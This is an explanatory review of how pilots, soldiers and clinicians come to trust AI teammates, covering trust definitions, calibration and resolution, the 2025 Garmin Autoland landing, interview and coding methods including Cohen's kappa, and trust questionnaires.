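# How professionals in high-stakes jobs come to trust AI teammates, and how researchers study it

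## What trust in an AI teammate is, and when it is well calibrated

Trust in AI teammates is a topic in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. An AI teammate is an AI system that carries out part of a shared task on its own initiative and adjusts to the people it works with, whereas a tool acts only when somebody operates it. Researchers study whether professionals whose mistakes can kill, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and soldiers, trust these systems, whether that trust fits what the systems can do, and what destroys it. Most of the theory predates AI teammates and comes from studies of automation going back to the 1970s. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a review of American military research, found notably less work on trust in AI itself.

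On 20 December 2025, two pilots over Colorado had to decide whether to let an automated system land their aircraft. They were flying a Beechcraft King Air out of Aspen without passengers when it abruptly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. They put on oxygen masks. Garmin Autoland, a system that can choose an airport, fly there and land with nobody at the controls, engaged by itself, as it is designed to do when cabin pressure fails. It selected an airport near Denver and began broadcasting "pilot incapacitation" to controllers, although both pilots were conscious. According to the operating company's statement in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the pilots decided to leave the system on because of the cloud, the mountains, the ice, the unexplained pressure loss and the system's all-or-nothing design. They watched it,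 ready to take over, and the aircraft landed safely. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft carried Autoland, and this was still its only recorded real-world activation (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

It is unclear whether the pilots trusted Autoland. The statement gives their decision and some reasons for it, but in the words of the company's chief executive. They may have left the system on because they were confident in it, or because they thought a hand-flown descent through icing cloud, with an unexplained fault on board, would be worse.

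### Trust, and what an operator does about it

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This became the standard definition. A volunteer at a computer who risks only a low score is hardly vulnerable, so on a strict reading many laboratory studies of trust measure something weaker.

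Calling trust an attitude separates it from behaviour. Lee and See use a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action. Other factors can intervene, so an operator who trusts the automation may still not use it, either because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

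Several terms related to trust have distinct meanings. *Trustworthiness* is how well the system actually performs and behaves, regardless of what anyone believes about it. *Reliance* is leaving a task to the system and not overriding it, as the King Air pilots did. *Compliance* is acting on a prompt or recommendation from the system. *Delegation* is handing over a task on one's own initiative. The Colorado flight involved no delegation because Autoland engaged automatically, but it would have if a pilot had pushed the Autoland button.

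An experiment at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory measured these behaviours separately. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), Army aviators managed four simulated flying tasks at once and could hand each one to automation. The software logged turning automation on after a prompt as compliance, turning it on without a prompt as delegation, and the total time it ran as reliance.

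Not everyone follows this scheme. The organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is an intention. Konaev and colleagues define it as confidence in a system's conclusions and in its ability to do its tasks, which is nearer to a belief. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) uses a willingness definition in its introduction and the attitude definition a few pages later. The definition matters because two studies may disagree about whether pilots "trust" a system only because one measured beliefs and the other counted switch presses.

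### What trust rests on

Two frameworks for the causes of trust recur in the literature. One, from Lee and See, divides the information an operator has about the machine into three kinds. *Performance* is what the system does, including how reliably it has done the task. *Process* is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation and make sense to the operator. *Purpose* is why the designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

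Before the King Air flight, Autoland had no performance record in real emergencies. Garmin called the flight the system's first start-to-finish use in a real emergency, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). Any trust the pilots had must have come from other sources, presumably training and test results, some understanding of how the system works, and knowledge of its purpose. That purpose only partly fit their situation, because Garmin built Autoland for a pilot who cannot land the aircraft, and these two probably could have landed it.

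Lee and See expect trust to be sturdier when it has several foundations rather than one, and less fragile when it draws on an agent's motives than when it draws only on its reliability. They cite mostly research on trust between people, some of it on couples, but a machine's purpose is harder to infer than a human partner's. Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible (use of) AI*, imagine a rescue robot that signals an interest in helping a victim and then drives past because nobody gave it the authority to leave its programmed route. A person who voiced the same intention could normally act on it. An operator therefore has to know both the machine's goal and how much freedom its designers gave it to pursue that goal.

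The other model, which Hoff and Bashir published in 2015 after reviewing 127 experiments, sorts trust by its source. *Dispositional* trust, as Zhang et al. summarise the model, is an enduring tendency to trust automation, and factors such as culture, age and gender influence it. It corresponds to the propensity to trust that questionnaires measure. *Situational* trust depends on the circumstances. For example, an overloaded operator may rely on automation that they would otherwise leave off. *Learned* trust comes from experience with the particular system and changes as that experience grows. The three combine into state trust, which is trust in one system at a given moment.

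A high propensity to trust does not necessarily make people gullible. In one experiment in Lee and See's review, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale caught 53.4 percent of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggest that more trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but say this needs testing.

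National differences are also hard to interpret. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey in which 70 percent of Chinese respondents and 25 percent of Americans said they trusted AI, but they also cite an earlier study in which Americans had the most positive view of robots. For professionals, occupation may matter as much as nationality. In a 1996 study that Lee and See describe, pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did, which is a reason to be cautious about experiments that use students in place of pilots.

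### Calibration and resolution

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do and leads to misuse. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation failed. The ship sailed off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Undertrust, which they call distrust, falls short of what the system can do and leads to disuse. In their example, a group of paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits.

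An operator can have the right amount of trust overall and still trust the system at the wrong moments. *Resolution* is the degree to which an operator trusts the system more when it is right than when it is wrong. Lee and See describe resolution as poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. They also define a related property, *specificity*, as the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the machine as a whole.

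In a hypothetical case, an AI system gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Operators A and B each accept 80 of the 100.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 64 (80%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 16 (80%) | 4 (20%) |
| Total accepted (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 0 points | 75 points |

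Both operators accept the system's advice at a rate equal to its reliability, so both are perfectly calibrated by that measure. But A accepts wrong advice as readily as right advice, which is what would happen on average if A accepted four in five recommendations at random.

Suppose that rejecting wrong advice leads to a correct decision and rejecting right advice leads to a mistake. Operator A then makes 68 correct decisions (64 right recommendations accepted and 4 wrong ones rejected), and operator B makes 92 (76 plus 16). An operator who accepted every recommendation without checking would make 80, which is 12 more than A, even though A's overall level of trust is ideal.

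An average trust score cannot distinguish the two operators. If each acceptance counts as 1 and each rejection as 0, both average 0.80. They differ in how well their trust matched the system's correctness in each case, and averaging discards that information. A single rating at the end of a session has the same defect, since A and B can both truthfully report that they trusted the system about 80 percent of the time. An operator who accepts 80 percent of recommendations may have accepted all twenty wrong ones or none of them.

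To measure resolution, a researcher needs a record of trust or behaviour for each case and must know which recommendations were wrong. Identifying the wrong ones is easy in a simulator because the experimenter plants the errors. At work, researchers may find out late or never, particularly when the operator overrode the system and nobody knows what would have happened if the operator had followed it. The example also uses acceptance, which is compliance, as a stand-in for trust.

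Professionals do not always adjust how much they use automation, even when its reliability changes considerably. Ranes and colleagues set their automation to 70 percent accuracy in half of the trials and 90 percent in the rest, and the aviators used it about equally in both. This could be poor calibration, or the aviators may not have had time to notice the difference, because each trial lasted only about five minutes.

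### From tool to teammate

The operator of a tool decides when it acts and is mainly uncertain about whether it will work, but an AI teammate decides some of what it does and when. The operator therefore has to predict what it will do unasked, notice when it has misread the situation, and know who is responsible for what. This makes process and purpose matter more than they do with a tool. A teammate's trustworthiness may also change over time. Konaev and colleagues point out that a machine-learning system's ability to learn and adapt raises new concerns about keeping trust appropriate. A pilot's experience with last year's version may be a poor guide to this year's.

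The American military wants machines that adapt to the state of their human partners and anticipate their intentions. This is one aim behind collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with a crewed fighter and carry out orders by themselves. Existing systems often meet only part of the definition of a teammate. Autoland takes the initiative but adjusts very little to the people on board. In one incident it reported two conscious pilots as incapacitated, and they could accept all of its help or none. The fighter system Auto-GCAS takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, then hands control back. Hobbs and Li count it as a success of human-machine teaming, but they note that it contains no machine learning. Much of the best evidence on trust in "AI teammates" comes from borderline systems like these.

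Some researchers think "teammate" is the wrong word for an AI. The disagreement dates to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague and Douglas Engelbart imagined it as a means of augmenting human ability. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the debate from there to the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, today's leading critic of "teammate". Shneiderman (2021) dismisses the stock picture of a human hand shaking a robot hand as archaic and prefers "supertools", powerful appliances that stay under human control. He argues that the teammate metaphor leads engineers to imitate people when they could exploit what computers do better, and that treating a machine as a colleague blurs responsibility. Sarkar (2023) adds that talk of "collaboration" with AI unfairly takes credit away from the people whose labour went into it.

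The usual reply is that the critics confuse two ideas. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the dispute, distinguishes a teammate *of* humans, which cooperates with them on interdependent problems, from a *human* teammate, which would have to resemble a person. The word "teammate" need only have the first meaning. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) points out that members of human teams also differ in authority and responsibility, so teaming does not imply equality. It also requires that an AI teammate never take control of the system from a human, which is too strict for aviation, where Auto-GCAS is designed to take control from the pilot and has saved lives by doing so.

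The more recent *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), a paper on military AI, argues instead that "tool" is the misleading word, because an opaque and sometimes unpredictable system is dangerous when its user expects it to behave like a hammer. The paper's model is the relationship between a handler and a military dog, in which the handler knows the dog well and treats it as a partner but doesn't mistake it for a person. Bruni et al., who build such AI systems professionally, find the debate over terms "quite sterile" and propose "sidekick".

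The reply seems right about the word's meaning, since initiative and adjustment are enough to distinguish these systems from tools, and neither requires a humanlike machine. It does less to answer the worry about psychology. Operators and designers hear a human word, however it is defined, and may adopt the expectations that come with it. Lyons and colleagues warn that treating AI as ethical leads people to expect a moral capacity it may not have. They also review evidence that people initially expect more of machines than of other people, and forgive machines' errors less. Researchers who introduce a system to pilots as their "teammate" may therefore be changing the attitude they are trying to study.

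### What researchers can measure

Researchers infer an operator's trust from the person's statements, behavior, and physiological responses. According to Konaev and colleagues, trust is hard to measure directly, so studies usually assess its effects or the factors that influence it.

Researchers use interviews and questionnaires to find out what people say about their trust. Ranes and colleagues gave their aviators a six-item questionnaire on propensity to trust before the session and a twelve-item checklist on trust in the automation after each trial. Self-report comes closest to the attitude itself because only the operator has access to it. But it depends on the operator's memory, interpretation of the wording, and willingness to be frank. It also usually produces an average for the whole session, which cannot distinguish operator A from operator B.

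Logs of what people do don't rely on memory, but they are not a direct measure of trust because behaviour has many causes. In the same experiment, the type of task predicted how much the seventeen aviators used the automation, while neither questionnaire did. Over 68 trials, they delegated the resource-management task 59 times and the tracking task 51 times, compared with 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They were also more likely to comply with a prompt when their workload was high, but this may have been because they needed help rather than because they trusted the automation more. With only seventeen people, the experiment could have missed a moderate link between stated trust and use, so it does not prove that the two are unrelated. The result is consistent with Lee and See's position that trust guides reliance without fully determining it.

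Bodily measures of trust include brain activity, heart signals, gaze and facial expression. They can be recorded continuously without interrupting the work, but they may reflect something other than trust. Ranes and colleagues recorded heart activity and eye movements but left them out of the trust analysis, reasoning that the bodily measures suitable for aviation track arousal, which fits stress better than trust. If a pilot's heart races while the aircraft lands itself, the pilot may be afraid of the system or of the mountains nearby.

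Zhang et al., who study automated vehicles, object that too much research uses questionnaires or laboratory experiments alone, and they combine all three kinds of evidence. The combination helps most when the measures conflict. If an operator reports high trust but keeps overriding the system, the researcher has a reason to ask why, and a questionnaire score alone would not have shown the conflict.

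## Interviews with professionals, and how the transcripts are coded

Interviews are the most direct way to learn why operators override a system they claim to trust. They can bring out reasons that nobody writing a questionnaire would have thought of. They also need no simulator or working machine, so researchers can use them to study AI teammates that do not exist yet. But the researcher decides whom to interview, what to ask and how to interpret the answers, and each decision can change the findings.

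### Recruiting and the interview guide

Pilots and surgeons are scarce and busy, and they often need permission to talk, so researchers can rarely interview a random sample of them. *Artificial intelligence in the aviation industry*, a study of 28 pilots, used a convenience sample, meaning whichever pilots the researchers could reach. Other studies use purposive sampling, in which researchers choose participants deliberately. Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, followed a Brisbane hospital as it introduced an AI system that flags abnormalities in chest scans. They used the department's organisational chart to make sure they included specialists, trainees and radiographers. People who agree to an interview may still differ from those who decline. When Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From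 resistance to reliance*, invited 23 radiologists to talk about trust in AI, 18 agreed. That is a good response rate, but the other five may have been the least interested in AI or the most hostile to it.

Interviewees also need to feel free to speak. The interviewer in Brisbane had no authority over the people he questioned, and the team promised that managers would not see anything that identified them. Military research also has to protect secrets. Weigand and Embacher, in *The Next Generation Cockpit* (2024), interviewed twelve fighter aircrew about the cockpit of a future European fighter. They dropped one transcript because a signed consent form was missing, and they kept remarks about particular aircraft vague to avoid exposing the aircraft's flaws. This vagueness is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from checking some of the findings against the details.

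Most of these studies use semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer works from a guide of main questions but can change their order or follow up an unexpected answer. Chupetlovska and colleagues built their guide from earlier research and divided it into five areas: the user, the system, its developer, ethics and patients. They tested it in three interviews within their own team, then revised the wording and order of the questions. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* used separate guides for developers and end users, both covering what the person understood by "trust" and "trustworthiness". Asking for definitions seems worth copying, given how much researchers themselves disagree about them.

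The interview guide affects the results. Sixteen of the 18 radiologists said that the institution behind an AI system influenced their trust in it. But the guide included the developer's reputation as a topic, so the figure probably shows how many thought it mattered once the subject came up, which is a weaker finding than if all 16 had raised it unprompted.

If the system does not exist yet, the interviewer has to describe it. MITRE (2018), a non-profit that does research for the US government, published a guide to designing human-machine teams in which the interviewer begins by painting "a picture of the envisioned autonomy" for the expert. The expert's answers depend on that picture. For example, a pilot who is told about a robotic wingman that responds to high-level commands has to guess how often it will misunderstand those commands.

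### Asking about one incident

The critical decision method ties an interview to one event, to avoid the kind of answer a pilot may give when asked how far they trust the autopilot in general, which is to recite the approved procedure. Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor described the method in 1989, after Klein's team had studied how fire commanders make decisions. The interviewee picks an incident in which their judgement made a difference and tells the story without interruption. The interviewer and interviewee then build a timeline and mark each point where the interviewee could have acted differently. The interviewer goes back through those points, asking what the person saw, what they expected to happen and which options they considered. The interviewer ends with hypothetical questions, such as what a novice would have done.

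An interviewer using this method with the pilots of the King Air flight over Colorado would ask about specific moments rather than "Did you trust Autoland?" The interviewer would ask when the pilots first noticed that Autoland had engaged, what they expected it to do next, and what would have made them switch it off. Their answers might show whether they trusted the system or only preferred it to the alternative.

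The method depends on memory, and people who know how an event ended tend to remember their earlier judgements as better than they were. Recordings help with part of this problem. For *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025), two test pilots and three engineers reviewed synchronised cockpit video, flight displays and graphs from tests they had conducted. They then rated how much they had trusted the aircraft from moment to moment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The recordings showed the order of events, but the participants still had to reconstruct how much they had trusted the aircraft, and they knew how each test had turned out.

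The method also requires participants to recall an incident, which they can't do for a machine they have never used. Even experienced professionals may not have a highly critical incident to recall. *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, 2021) found that none of its four experienced pilots had ever been through one.

### From recording to themes

Researchers transcribe the recordings before analysing them. Weigand and Embacher used "intelligent verbatim" transcription, which leaves out filler words and false starts. This makes the text easier to read, but it can remove evidence about trust, such as a long hesitation before "yes, I trust it". Chupetlovska and colleagues used automatic transcription services, and a radiologist on the team then checked the text against the audio, especially the technical terms.

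Researchers next code the transcripts by attaching short labels, called codes, to passages. One of the pilots in Munich said that you can talk to a young co-pilot to learn what to expect from them, and then asked about an AI, "How does it tell how good it is?" A coder might label this "cannot judge the AI's ability". Researchers then group related codes into themes, a procedure called thematic analysis. Zhang and colleagues grouped this remark with comments about nervous passengers and requests for explanations, under the theme of trustworthiness.

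Coders can easily confuse trustworthiness, trust and reliance, which trust researchers try to keep separate. "It works well" is a judgement of trustworthiness, "I feel safe with it" expresses trust, and "I leave it on" describes reliance. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), the coder reanalysed 68 interviews with students and teachers and sorted passages along these lines. Studies of pilots would benefit from doing the same.

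Researchers disagree about what coding should produce. Grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in 1967, aims to produce a theory. Researchers start the analysis after the first few interviews, compare each new passage with earlier ones, and choose further interviewees who can test or extend their emerging ideas. Some versions include axial coding, which links codes to one another, for instance as conditions and consequences. Researchers stop interviewing at saturation, the point when new interviews no longer change the categories. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a study of software practitioners, uses both axial coding and saturation. A grounded theorist claims to have explained a process, such as how an operator moves from suspicion to reliance, in a way that fits the people in the study.

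Researchers who use reflexive thematic analysis claim less objectivity for their results. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke set out its six phases in 2006: read the transcripts repeatedly, code them, group the codes into candidate themes, check the themes against the data, define and name them, and write up the result. Themes can change a great deal between phases. For *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of how software engineering students rely on AI, the first author grouped the codes into seven candidate themes, and the final analysis has two. Braun and Clarke think researchers create themes rather than discover them in the transcripts. The result is a reasoned interpretation, and an analyst with a different background might produce another. "Reflexive" means that researchers are supposed to examine how their own assumptions affect what they see.

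Researchers who use a codebook fix at least some of the categories in advance. Weigand and Embacher took their four main categories from the goals of the European fighter programme and let the sub-categories come from the interviews. Naicker and colleagues coded freely first, then sorted the results into an existing framework for explaining why health technologies succeed or fail. Codebook researchers claim to describe systematically what a group of people said about a set of questions. This suits a team that needs answers to particular questions, but the team can more easily miss a concern that fits none of the categories.

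Studies mix these approaches, sometimes awkwardly. Zhang and colleagues followed Braun and Clarke's phases, but they also concluded that trustworthiness was secondary for their pilots, partly because it came up less often than other reservations. Counting mentions makes more sense with a codebook and a larger group, since one talkative pilot among four can change the ranking.

### Whether two coders should agree

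If coding describes what is in a transcript, two people who code the same transcript should get similar results. Researchers often check this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960. It measures how much two coders agree beyond what chance would produce.

Suppose Ana and Ben each read 100 excerpts and decide whether to apply the code "fear of losing control".

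| | Ben applies the code | Ben does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana applies the code | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Ana does not | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 65 = 85 excerpts, so the observed agreement is 0.85. Some of this would happen even if they coded at random. Ana applies the code to 25 percent of the excerpts and Ben to 30 percent, so by chance both would apply it to 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 of them. Both would leave it off 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 of them. Chance agreement is therefore 0.075 + 0.525 = 0.60. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

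κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625

The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A widely used 1977 scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch labels scores from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though they admitted that their cut-offs were arbitrary. The label seems generous here, because the coders agreed on only 20 of the 35 excerpts to which at least one of them applied the code.

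Kappa also depends on how common the code is. Suppose Ana and Ben both apply a rarer code to 2 excerpts, both leave it off 83, and split on the remaining 15 as before. Observed agreement is still 0.85, but chance agreement rises to about 0.83, so kappa drops to about 0.13. This matters for trust research because the most important remarks, such as an account of a near-collision, may be rare.

The case for requiring agreement is that readers usually cannot see the transcripts, especially military ones, so without a second coder they have to take one person's word for what the pilots said. Disagreements are also useful, because if Ana and Ben keep coding the same kind of remark differently, they probably have not defined the code clearly enough.

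Braun and Clarke reject the requirement for agreement between coders in reflexive analysis. If coding is interpretation, there is no single right answer for coders to agree on, and a high kappa may only show that both had the same training. Pressure to agree also favours shallow codes, because two people can spot the word "workload" more reliably than a pilot's unspoken fear of becoming redundant. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), a reflexive study of practitioners, reports no agreement score for this reason.

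Whether a second coder is a reasonable test seems to depend on the claim. If a paper reports that 17 of 18 radiologists named accuracy or reliability as a key factor in their trust, a second coder should be able to recount the transcripts and get about 17. If a paper argues that pilots relate to a machine as a parent does to a child, two coders could agree perfectly on which excerpts mention parenting and the argument could still be wrong. That argument depends on the quotations and on whether the researcher has dealt with the remarks that don't fit.

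In the study by Naicker and colleagues, one researcher coded every transcript, a second reviewed some of them along with the draft codebook, and the two discussed their differences until they agreed. This process catches careless errors, but because the team did not calculate an agreement score, readers cannot tell how much the two disagreed before their discussion.

Researchers are now having the same argument about language models. Researchers who tried *DeTAILS* (2025), a tool that uses a language model to help with thematic analysis, came to trust it because they could check and correct its output, and the agreement scores were high. But the tool led them to think mostly about the model's suggestions and much less about their own assumptions. Braun and Clarke oppose any use of generative AI for reflexive analysis because, they argue, it cannot do the required meaning-making. Their objection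 is much weaker for codebook work, where the whole task is to apply a fixed definition consistently.

### What pilots have told interviewers

The largest and most straightforward of the studies of pilots was published in 2017. Researchers visited eleven US Air Force units and interviewed 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots for 20 to 30 minutes each. The pilots first answered questions about the ground collision avoidance system already on their aircraft, then read short descriptions of two future systems. One was an automatic *air* collision avoidance system, which would steer a fighter away from other aircraft at the last moment. The other was an autonomous wingman, a robotic aircraft that would fly itself under the flight lead's orders. The interviewer then asked what the biggest barrier to trusting each system would be.

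The pilots mostly worried about how the collision system would perform. They did not want it to interfere when they flew close to another aircraft on purpose, such as to train for a dogfight or inspect battle damage. Some feared that in close formation it might dodge one aircraft and hit another, and others doubted the data links it would need. F-22 pilots also said it could put them at a disadvantage in combat.

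The wingman drew a wider range of objections than the collision system. The most prominent was that commanding it would add work to an already overloaded cockpit. Pilots also doubted its reliability and its ability to adapt to new situations, disliked having no human decision-maker aboard, and worried that it could be hacked or fly into them. The researchers offered two explanations for the difference. A wingman would have to cope with many situations, while the collision system has only one task. The collision system had also been flight-tested. The wingman was still largely an idea, so some of the objections may just reflect uncertainty about what it would be.

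The question about the "biggest trust barrier" prompted pilots to name problems, so the list is weak evidence of how much they would have trusted either system overall. They also volunteered benefits, such as avoiding a collision as a last resort and sending a machine instead of a person on the most dangerous missions.

Zhang and colleagues interviewed four pilots for about an hour and a half each. The pilots had an average of 9,230 flying hours. Three were test pilots with a fighter background, and the fourth had flown for an airline. All four were open to AI in principle, but they feared it would help when flying was easy and get in the way when it was hard. One had tried a research prototype and said that if it were a human co-pilot, he would "throw him out my flight deck", because it did not think ahead.

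The conclusion that trustworthiness came second for these pilots depends on the coding. Zhang and colleagues filed the complaint about the prototype under "AI that is not really intelligent". In Lee and See's framework, a system's capability is one of the main foundations of trust, so another coder could have filed the complaint under trust, which would then have looked like the pilots' chief concern. A second finding depends less on the coding: these pilots cared more about whether the AI could handle a complicated flight than about how it explained itself, which is what designers tend to work on.

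Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023), in *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*, interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots about ethics and analysed the interviews thematically. The pilots saw themselves as parents of a machine that was still growing up. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might still trust it after an early unethical act. If it did the same thing once they considered it mature, they would probably lose trust in it. To trust it again, they would want to understand how it had reached its decision, though they doubted that they could. They would also expect some sign that it was improving.

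The idea is interesting but hard to apply to real software. An AI teammate may change overnight with an update, rather than maturing gradually and visibly as a child does. It is unclear whether a pilot should treat the new version as an adult. The pilots' leniency also fits poorly with the evidence that people forgive machines less readily than they forgive each other.

### Predicted trust and reported trust

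Most of these pilots had never worked with the kind of system they were discussing, so they were predicting how much they would trust it. People are often poor at predicting their own attitudes.

After the interviews in the 2017 study, most of the pilots had a chance to talk to an expert on the air collision system. When the expert showed them a video of it working in a high-speed close pass, the researchers saw trust change almost at once. Nobody measured the effect, but if one video can do that, the barriers the pilots had just listed did not reliably predict how they would feel about the system itself. Their new attitude may have been no better founded, since a video of one success is weak evidence of how often the system fails.

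Lopez's pilots predicted that they would forgive an AI teammate as a parent forgives a child, and a later parallel has partly tested this. For *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, researchers held focus groups with people who had just done a team task with a simulated AI teammate that behaved unethically. Participants trusted the AI less afterward, although they would still rely on it to do its tasks, and neither apologies nor denials restored their trust. This does not refute the pilots, who were describing a machine they had trained themselves over a long period, but it suggests that people may find it harder to forgive an AI than they predict.

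The hospital in Brisbane offers a better comparison, because Naicker and colleagues conducted 16 interviews before the AI arrived, 9 during the rollout and 18 afterwards. At first, most of the obstacles staff described were organisational. During and after the rollout, technical problems became the most prominent, including inaccurate results, poor fit with other software and too much information. A hospital that had interviewed people only beforehand would have prepared for the wrong problems, or at least missed some. Some of the shift may have occurred because the interviewees changed, since only nine people took part more than once.

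The usual defence of interviewing people about a system that doesn't exist yet is that the interviews are meant to shape its design, and that designers need them most at this stage. Weigand and Embacher cite engineering standards that call for involving users from the concept stage onwards, and the aircrew they interviewed most feared getting too much information and having a cockpit designed without them. Hearing this early is clearly useful. One of the Munich pilots recalled a project whose engineers wanted to stop the aircraft from entering forbidden areas, and he pointed out that the mission might lie inside one. His objection rests on his knowledge of the job, so it is valid whether or not he would have trusted the finished system.

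This reply works for claims about the work but much less well for claims about trust, because pilots know their workload, their tactics and how plans go wrong far better than they know what their attitudes will be. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians. Many of their worries about AI resembled the pilots', such as unreliability, loss of professional autonomy and extra friction in the work. When people in such different jobs raise the same concerns, designers should take them seriously. But the agreement could also come from widely heard stories about AI, and it does not show that the concerns would last through a year of daily use.

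Even when interviews are used to guide design, they often don't settle which option to choose. The fighter aircrew were almost evenly split on whether to command drones by voice. Some liked the idea because they already talk to other pilots that way and can keep looking outside while they speak. Others thought speech recognition was too unreliable, especially under high G-forces. A simulator trial could settle the question, whereas more interviews probably couldn't.

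Health researchers increasingly interview people who have used the AI in question, and their answers are more specific than those of people who have only read about it. All 18 radiologists in the study by Chupetlovska and colleagues had used AI, and all mentioned time. Two would turn down even a very accurate program if it slowed them down much. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Danish clinicians piloting a screening model first worked out what its output meant, then weighed the risk, and then decided whether to rely on it. Some clinicians in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* who had tried AI note-taking were glad of its visible mistakes, because they expected people to over-rely on a system that seemed perfect.

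Experience does not make trust well calibrated, however. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, doctors using an AI system for chest X-rays gained confidence in it when its output matched their own reading or a radiologist's report. That is a natural check, but a doctor who relies on their own reading will lose trust in the system whenever it is right and they are wrong, which is when it would be most useful. Interviews can uncover this habit but cannot measure how often it misleads doctors.

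Pilots now have more chances to speak from experience. For *Getting Along With Autonomous Teammates*, Duan, Weng and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who had taken part in an eight-hour experiment with autonomous teammates in an aircraft simulator. In *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, Hodges (2025) describes a 2025 exercise in which the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E each controlled two semi-autonomous drones in the air. By February 2026, the first collaborative combat aircraft were flying and in testing, according to AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). Researchers could interview the same pilots before and after they fly with these aircraft and compare what each pilot predicted with what happened. They would have to recruit more people than they need, because people change jobs. For *Patient and staff acceptability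 of an artificial intelligence software*, a British study of AI for chest X-rays, researchers planned to interview hospital staff before and after the software arrived, but two of the staff had changed jobs by then.

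## Surveys of pilots and soldiers, and what trust questionnaires measure

Interviews with a dozen pilots can show why they distrust a system, but not how many other pilots feel the same way. A survey can show how many, if its questions measure trust and its respondents resemble the rest of the profession. Both conditions are hard to meet. Researchers have disagreed about the most popular trust questionnaire since at least 2008, and most of the pilots and soldiers surveyed either volunteered or were people a researcher could reach.

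### How researchers build and check a questionnaire

A trust questionnaire lists statements, called items, that people rate on a range such as 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). A set of items that researchers combine into one score is called a scale. People may misread any one item, but averaging several items partly cancels out such errors.

The most widely used trust scale has twelve items and comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force that became a journal article in 2000. The team wanted to derive the components of trust from data instead of theory. They first asked seven graduate students of English or linguistics which words had to do with trust. Then 120 students rated how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or distrust. Finally, 30 students each compared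 every pair in a set of 30 of the words. The team grouped words that students judged similar and turned the groups into statements. For example, the group containing "deception", "lie", "phony" and "cheat" became "The system is deceptive". The first five items express distrust and the other seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system".

The students judged the meanings of words. None of them took part as a pilot or soldier, and nobody operated a machine. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires at George Mason University, gave the checklist 46 percent on a 13-point list of good practice. They found no definition of trust and no test of reliability or validity, and they could not tell whether anyone had tested the finished sentences. The low score may reflect the field as much as the checklist, since a newer scale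 with a similar name gets only 62 percent in the database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025).

Other researchers have since run the missing tests. One is for reliability, in the sense of whether the items give consistent answers. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. If a scale has *k* items and the average correlation between them is *r*, its standardised form is

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

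*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.94 for the twelve items in a study of 270 people, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.57 between items. Researchers usually regard an alpha above 0.8 as good.

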